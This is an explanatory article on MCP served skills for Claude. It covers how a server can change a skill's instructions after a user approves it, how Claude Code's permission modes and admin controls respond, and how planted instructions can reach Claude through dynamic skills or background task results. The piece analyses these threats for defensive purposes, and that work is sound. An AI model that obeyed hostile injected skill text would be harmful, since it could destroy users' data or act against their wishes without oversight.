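The MCP project publishes a table of which clients support which extensions. Cornelißen recommends that developers consult it and test their servers with other clients as well as Claude, because support in clients and development kits is still incomplete, according to the specification. For now, a company that serves skills should probably also keep its installable versions available, which means updating two copies of the same instructions. Served skills were supposed to eliminate that part of the work.

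In November, one developer logged about 2,000 refused discovery requests per server, an average of 67 a day. Clients were therefore already checking for the new revision of the protocol, but the count doesn't measure how many people were using them, since one client can check many times. After the upgrade, all calls moved to the new revision.

The same developer found that the locally installed copy of the skill was out of date. If even a skill's maintainer can end up with an old copy, customers who installed it months ago are likely to have one too.

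The other developer, PDFops, had three problems with the new software development kit and tested its server with only one client. Neither case shows what a typical developer should expect, and PDFops's server may work well in other clients.

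## Who controls the instructions Claude receives

A served skill can differ each time Claude needs it because the client gets the text from the server, whereas a skill on a user's computer stays the same until somebody replaces it. If the company that runs the server rewrites a procedure, Claude may be following the new version minutes later, although the user has installed nothing. Cornelißen warns that a skill from an outside server lets a third party help steer the model, and that every update does so again.

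### What servers could already influence

Servers could influence Claude long before November 2026, since the model reads the descriptions of their tools and the results of its tool calls. According to Anthropic, a server can also change its list of tools during a connection, and in the terminal Claude Code fetches the new list without the user reconnecting. When Claude loads a tool by searching for it, it can read up to 16,384 characters of the tool's description, or about 4,000 tokens at four characters per token. That is almost as long as the skills in the earlier illustration.

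A server could therefore already slip Claude a procedure before skills existed. The larger change is that such a procedure now looks ordinary. An instruction to search the team's messages first would be suspicious in a tool description, which is supposed to explain the tool. In the invented renewal review, the same instruction is step two. Skills are meant to direct the model across several tools, including other companies' tools, so an unwelcome instruction is harder to notice.

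Instructions are also harder to check than tool calls. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast MCP's typed interfaces with skills, which consist of natural-language instructions and optional scripts. A client can automatically reject a call that has a number where the tool expects a city, but it has no comparable rule for rejecting bad instructions.

How much this matters depends on what else Claude can reach. A skill gives the invented hosting company little new power over its own service, because the company already stores its customer's database and could damage the data without Claude's help. But the skill can also influence what Claude does with files on the user's computer, company messages or another server that makes payments. A user who connects Claude to more systems has to place more trust in the author of every skill.

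### The case for one maintained copy

Anthropic presents automatic updates as an advantage because developers can release tools and guidance together, so the instructions no longer go out of date when a developer renames a tool.

The argument is strongest when a team serves its own skills. *FastMCP 4.2* (Nowack, 2026) describes a toolkit that lets a team keep its skills on one server. Every agent then reads the same copy, even if its client can't yet load served skills in the standard way. The team controls both the server and the agents, so no outside party gains any influence.

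Fast updates can also make users safer. Suppose the hosting company discovers that its restore procedure sometimes loses records. If customers have installed their own copies of the skill, the company has to persuade each of them to update, and some never will. Yahhi's outdated installed copy lacked two newer rules. Now that the skill is on the server, a change reaches every user within five minutes.

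An attacker who takes over the server can also reach every user in the same five minutes, whereas installed copies would stay the same until somebody updated them. With a competent vendor, outdated instructions are probably much more common than hostile ones, but a hostile one could do far more damage.

A server can also give different users different instructions. Anthropic promotes this as a way to supply playbooks for a particular account or organisation. A dishonest server could use it to show harmless text to a security reviewer and something else to a chosen customer. Yahhi recommends letting clients read skills without signing in, which would help outsiders inspect them, but an inspector can't tell whether signed-in customers receive the same text. Two users could compare the checksums in their manifests, and a mismatch would prove that they had received different files, but mismatches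 are normal when playbooks are tailored.

### When Claude Code asks the user

Claude Code has several permission modes, which determine what Claude can do without asking. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Manual mode requires the user's approval for most file edits, shell commands and network access. Auto mode replaces this approval with checks by the classifier, a separate model that reviews actions before Claude takes them. Accept-edits mode (`acceptEdits`) is for users who don't want to approve every file edit.

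Cornelißen checked the rules for served skills in Claude Code's documentation two days after the release. In Manual and accept-edits modes, Claude Code asks the user whether to load the skill. The user can choose "Allow this version", which lasts until the server changes any of the skill's files. In auto mode, the classifier decides without asking the user.

Most people will start with the classifier. Auto mode has been the built-in starting mode in the terminal and VS Code since version 2.1.283, and served skills require a later version. Anyone who can load a served skill therefore starts in auto mode there unless a setting changes the default. It's also easy to switch to auto mode later. In a Manual mode prompt that Anthropic shows for a shell command, one of the four answers approves the command and switches to auto mode, after which a skill can load without asking the user.

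Cornelißen considers the default rather generous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the mode exists because constant questions kept users from starting a large task and walking away, and some developers responded by turning off permission checks altogether. A classifier that reviews every action is better than no checks, but it is not obviously better than a person who reads a new skill from an unfamiliar server.

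Users can set an ask rule for a server, which makes Claude Code request approval every time it loads one of that server's skills, even in auto mode. An organisation can do the same for a connector with the "Restrict to Ask" setting. Ask rules are stricter for tools. Claude Code never automatically approves a tool that an ask rule covers, even in `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips most checks.

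Deny rules can keep Claude from using one or all of a server's tools. To be sure of excluding a server's skills, a user can disable the server in the `/mcp` panel. This stops Claude Code from connecting to the server, so the user also loses its tools.

### One changed line

Consider the invented `restore-backup` skill again. Its third instruction is to restore the backup to a new database. The user has reviewed the skill and chosen "Allow this version". One night the hosting company changes the line:

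```
Before:  3. Restore the backup to a new database.
After:   3. Restore the backup over the old database.
```

The next day the user asks Claude to recover some lost orders. What happens depends on the setting:

| Setting | How Claude Code treats the changed skill |
|---|---|
| Auto mode | The classifier decides whether to load it, and the user sees no question. |
| Manual or accept-edits mode | Claude Code asks again, because a file has changed. |
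| Ask rule for the server | Claude Code asks, as it does every time. |
| "Restrict to Ask" on the connector | Claude Code asks, as it does every time. |
| Server disabled | The skill can't load. |

An ask rule can make changes to a skill easy to miss, although it looks like the strictest option. Suppose the user loads the skill five times a day for 20 working days, and the company changes it twice. Claude Code asks 100 times under an ask rule, but only three times under "Allow this version", once at the start and once after each change, so a new prompt means the skill has changed. A user who has said yes 60 times under an ask rule may well approve a changed skill at the 61st prompt without looking, unless the prompt draws attention to the change.

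Cornelißen recommends the ask rule for a server whose skills the user hasn't examined, at least until it is clear what the server supplies. That seems right, but for a familiar server in Manual mode, "Allow this version" may lead users to read more carefully, because they see fewer prompts.

Loading the skill doesn't overwrite anything. Claude still has to call the restore tool, which gives the client a second chance to intervene. In Manual mode, the user may see that the call names the old database. In auto mode, the classifier reviews each tool call for destructive actions, such as deleting large numbers of files. It could stop this call, but it would have to identify which database the call would overwrite, since the user did ask Claude to restore a backup.

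Checking tool calls won't detect every harmful change. For example, the company could add a line telling Claude to recommend its most expensive plan whenever a customer asks how to avoid losing data. Claude would only be writing an answer, so there would be no suspicious tool call to detect. It is easier to imagine a legitimate company applying this kind of commercial pressure than committing sabotage.

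#### What the checksum can and cannot settle

The changed line gives SKILL.md a different checksum, so Claude Code can detect that the user's approval no longer applies. Correcting a spelling mistake would have the same effect.

Whether the new line is harmful depends on what the old database contains. Overwriting it may be sensible if every record is corrupt, and saves the customer from paying for two databases, but if it holds a week of good orders that arrived after the backup, they will be destroyed. The skill doesn't include that information, so no calculation on its bytes can reveal it. A person or classifier that reads the line without knowing about the database can't be sure either.

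A skill can start behaving differently even if its own files stay the same. A script may depend on other software that it downloads when it runs. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* points out that the script's author doesn't have to specify which version of that software to use, and that a malicious author may deliberately leave it open. If that software changes, the script behaves differently but its checksum stays the same. A web page that a skill tells Claude to read can also change without affecting the skill's checksums, because the page isn't in the manifest.

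Dynamic files have no checksums, so a client that compared only manifests could miss a change in them. Anthropic advertises tailored playbooks as one use, so "Allow this version" may offer the least protection for some of the most useful skills.

### What applies in the Claude apps

The questions described above belong to Claude Code. In the Claude apps, the known controls are coarser and mostly determine which servers and tools Claude can use.

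On Team and Enterprise plans, only admins can add connectors on Claude's website, and a Team admin also has to enable served skills. On individual plans, served skills are on by default, so someone who added a connector last year for its tools may now receive its skills too, without having chosen to. Cornelißen objects to treating tools and skills as the same, because a user can trust a server's tools without trusting the instructions it writes for the model.

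Users of the apps have more information about installed skills. Anthropic's *Skills per organizzazioni, partner, l'ecosistema* describes a preview of a new skill's full contents, which lets users see what it does before enabling it. Skills that an admin supplies are on by default, but users can turn them off individually. A preview is a good check on text that stays the same, but for a served skill it could show only what the server was supplying at the time. Users of the apps may not be asked when a skill changes.

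Admins can limit the damage by blocking tools. If an organisation blocks the hosting company's tool for deleting databases, Claude can't use it in chat, in the desktop app or in Claude Code, whatever a skill recommends. This is more dependable than judging every version of every skill.

The "ask" setting is applied less consistently than blocking. When an organisation sets a connector's tool to "ask", Claude Code normally requests approval for every call, and users can't turn these requests off. But the setting doesn't reach Claude Code in the desktop app's local sessions or in its sessions that run on another machine over SSH, where Claude Code applies its ordinary permission rules instead. Anthropic's documentation described this behaviour for tools shortly before the release. An admin who wants to rely on "Restrict to Ask" for skills should test it in the desktop app first.

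The settings for blocking whole servers have the same limitation. A list of forbidden servers can block a connector in an ordinary terminal session, but not in those desktop sessions. Instead, a user can disconnect the connector on Claude's website, or the organisation can block its tools.

*Agent Skill Security* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a configuration that lets administrators of OpenAI's programming agent Codex accept skills only from named sources and forbid implicit invocation, so the agent can't open a skill on its own initiative. A hostile skill would then take effect only if a user chose it. Users would also have to know which skill they needed, which removes much of the convenience.

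### What the specification asks of clients

The March draft of the extension (Model Context Protocol, 2026) required clients to treat skills as untrusted input. According to Arcade, the version shortly before the final one had the same principle. The requirement seems odd at first, because the usual defence against prompt injection is to treat outside text as information and not follow any instructions in it, but a skill is useless if the model doesn't follow it.

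The requirement makes sense if "untrusted" refers to authority. Claude can follow the steps in the hosting company's skill for restoring a backup because the user asked for one. The skill shouldn't be able to override the user's wishes or give Claude permissions the user hasn't granted. A model still has to use its own judgment, rather than a written rule, to decide where helpful guidance ends.

The draft also recommended that users be able to inspect a skill before it loads, and that clients list skills where users can turn them on and off. Arcade adds that clients should disclose which server a skill came from. Claude Code's command names partly do this by including the name of the connection, as in `/hosting:restore-backup`. But the user may have chosen that name, so it doesn't prove which company wrote the skill.

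According to Cornelißen, clients have to wait until a skill is needed before fetching its files, so connecting to a server doesn't by itself give the model the full text of its skills. The model does get their names and descriptions from the start, and the server supplies those too.

#### Scripts and permissions

The specification is stricter about code. Red Hat's *agent skills explore security threats and controls* (2026) warns that running a skill's scripts is a security risk. If a client ran a server's scripts automatically, the server's operator could run any program on the user's computer. The March draft described this as a route to remote code execution and required the user to opt in for each skill before the client ran its scripts or hooks. Arcade's later account also rules out running code implicitly.

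This closes the most direct route, but a skill can also contain plain-English instructions for Claude to write a command and execute it. The result may be the same as running a script from the skill's folder, and the client's only safeguard is its ordinary permission check on shell commands. In Manual mode the user sees the command, while in auto mode the classifier again decides whether to allow it.

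A skill's front matter can also list tools that its author wants the model to use without asking the user. This saves time for an installed skill, but a server that could do it would be granting itself permissions. mcp-use, writing about the draft, therefore advises clients to get the user's approval before activating a skill or its list of allowed tools.

#### Who enforces the rules

A server can't detect whether a client shows its user a warning, and MCP has no way to disconnect a client that doesn't. The working group merged conformance tests on 11 September 2026, two days before the final specification, according to Model Context Protocol. Developers can use them to check their software, but users still depend on their client's developer to implement the protections well.

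Kale (2026) makes a related criticism of the 2026-07-28 revision, which served skills require, in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*. Kale, who has spent two years connecting agents to business software, argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems they run. Companies that keep their old security setup will be exposed to attacks that their network tools can't detect. A changed skill is a good example, because it looks to a network monitor like an ordinary text file from a server the company already uses.

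While the extension was still in development, the Agentic AI Foundation asked whether a client should trust a server's skills automatically, whether users should see where a skill came from, and whether administrators should be able to approve, block or pin skills.

Claude Code now addresses most of these questions, but "Allow this version" controls only whether it has to ask for approval again. It doesn't pin the skill, which would keep the approved version working after the server published a new one. A customer who distrusts the new restore procedure can refuse it, but needs a separate copy to be sure of keeping the old one.

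### Studies of unsafe skills and injected instructions

Most evidence on unsafe skills comes from skills that people install. The largest sample here is from *Agent Skills in the Wild*. SafeDep reports that the study collected 42,447 skills and analysed 31,132 of them. The study found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the analysed skills, or about 8,100, and sorted the vulnerabilities into 14 patterns in four categories.

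That rate is worrying, but a vulnerability isn't proof of malice, because a careless author can write a skill that exposes data. The percentage is a share of skills rather than uses, so it doesn't show how often people encounter a vulnerable one. Companies such as Shopify and Atlassian have more to lose from a bad skill than an anonymous author does, so the rate among the skills they serve could be much lower. The rate across all served skills could rise once thousands of smaller servers begin to offer them.

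OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), from a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, explains that a bad skill can do so much harm because skills run with all the privileges of the agent that uses them and mix instructions with code. It also criticises the registries that distribute skills for doing little to establish where a skill came from. Serving a skill from its vendor's own server doesn't reduce those privileges, but it does make the skill's origin clearer. A customer who connects to the vendor's real address knows whose server supplied the skill, whereas a copy in a public collection could be from anyone.

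Li, Wu and colleagues describe a "consent gap" between what a user approves and what a skill can do afterwards. They cite a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill delivered ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The ban on running served scripts automatically should make such attacks harder through MCP. But the consent gap may be wider for served skills, because their text can change after the user has approved it. In Manual mode, Claude Code closes that part of the gap by asking for approval again.

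Vaughan reports on SkillSafetyBench, which tests how agents behave when the user's request is harmless but the material around it is not. It has 155 adversarial cases built on 47 tasks in six areas of risk. A relevant skill or a local file could steer the agents into unsafe behavior, so users can't protect themselves just by being careful about what they ask Claude to do.

These cases are also difficult for automatic filters. A filter can look for phrases used in crude attacks, such as an instruction to ignore safety rules, but a subtle attack looks like company policy. An instruction to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address could be theft, or it could be how the company's accountant gets the invoices. Telling the difference requires information about the company's arrangements, and skills often describe systems and rules that are new to the model.

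Such instructions can also come through an honest vendor's server. Anthropic warns that a server that fetches outside content can expose users to prompt injection, even if they have good reason to trust the server. For example, a server that searches support tickets returns text that strangers wrote. If it also builds a dynamic skill from customer records or a shared document, anyone who can edit those sources may be able to add to Claude's instructions. A developer can avoid this by keeping outside text in tool results, where Claude has more reason to treat it as data.

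### Jobs that run without an audience

Faisal describes the November features as a way for Claude to work for longer without a person watching. That makes them appealing, but it also means fewer people will be looking when something goes wrong. The design of Tasks supports this concern, although it doesn't show how often problems would result.

Claude Code's permission checks apply to what Claude does. When Claude asks a server to start a long job, the user or the classifier can review that one tool call. The server may then carry out hundreds of steps, or run an agent of its own, and none of those steps is a tool call by Claude. In the twelve-minute database job, Claude Code can review the request to replace a table but not the copying and deleting that follow.

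Regular status checks don't fill this gap. The client in that example polls about 180 times, but the server writes every reply. The replies show whether the server reports progress, but they can't confirm that it is doing the promised work. An elicitation can bring the user back at an important moment, but only if the server sends one.

When a background task finishes, its result goes to Claude without appearing in the conversation, and if Claude is idle, it starts working with the result at once. Suppose a server summarises 500 support tickets and its summary repeats instructions planted in one of them. Claude could begin acting on those instructions while the user is away, and the user wouldn't find the summary in the conversation afterwards. Claude's tool calls would still have to pass the usual checks, so the session's permission mode matters most when the user is away.

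Users can keep such jobs in the foreground by setting the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_MCP_AUTO_BACKGROUND_MS` to 0, which makes Claude wait for every MCP tool call in an interactive session, including those that become tasks. Pressing Esc then ends the call, and Claude Code asks the server to cancel the job. Waiting for every call gives up the main benefit of Tasks. If a job only reads data, a user can reasonably leave it in the background and put an ask rule on the tools Claude might use with the result.
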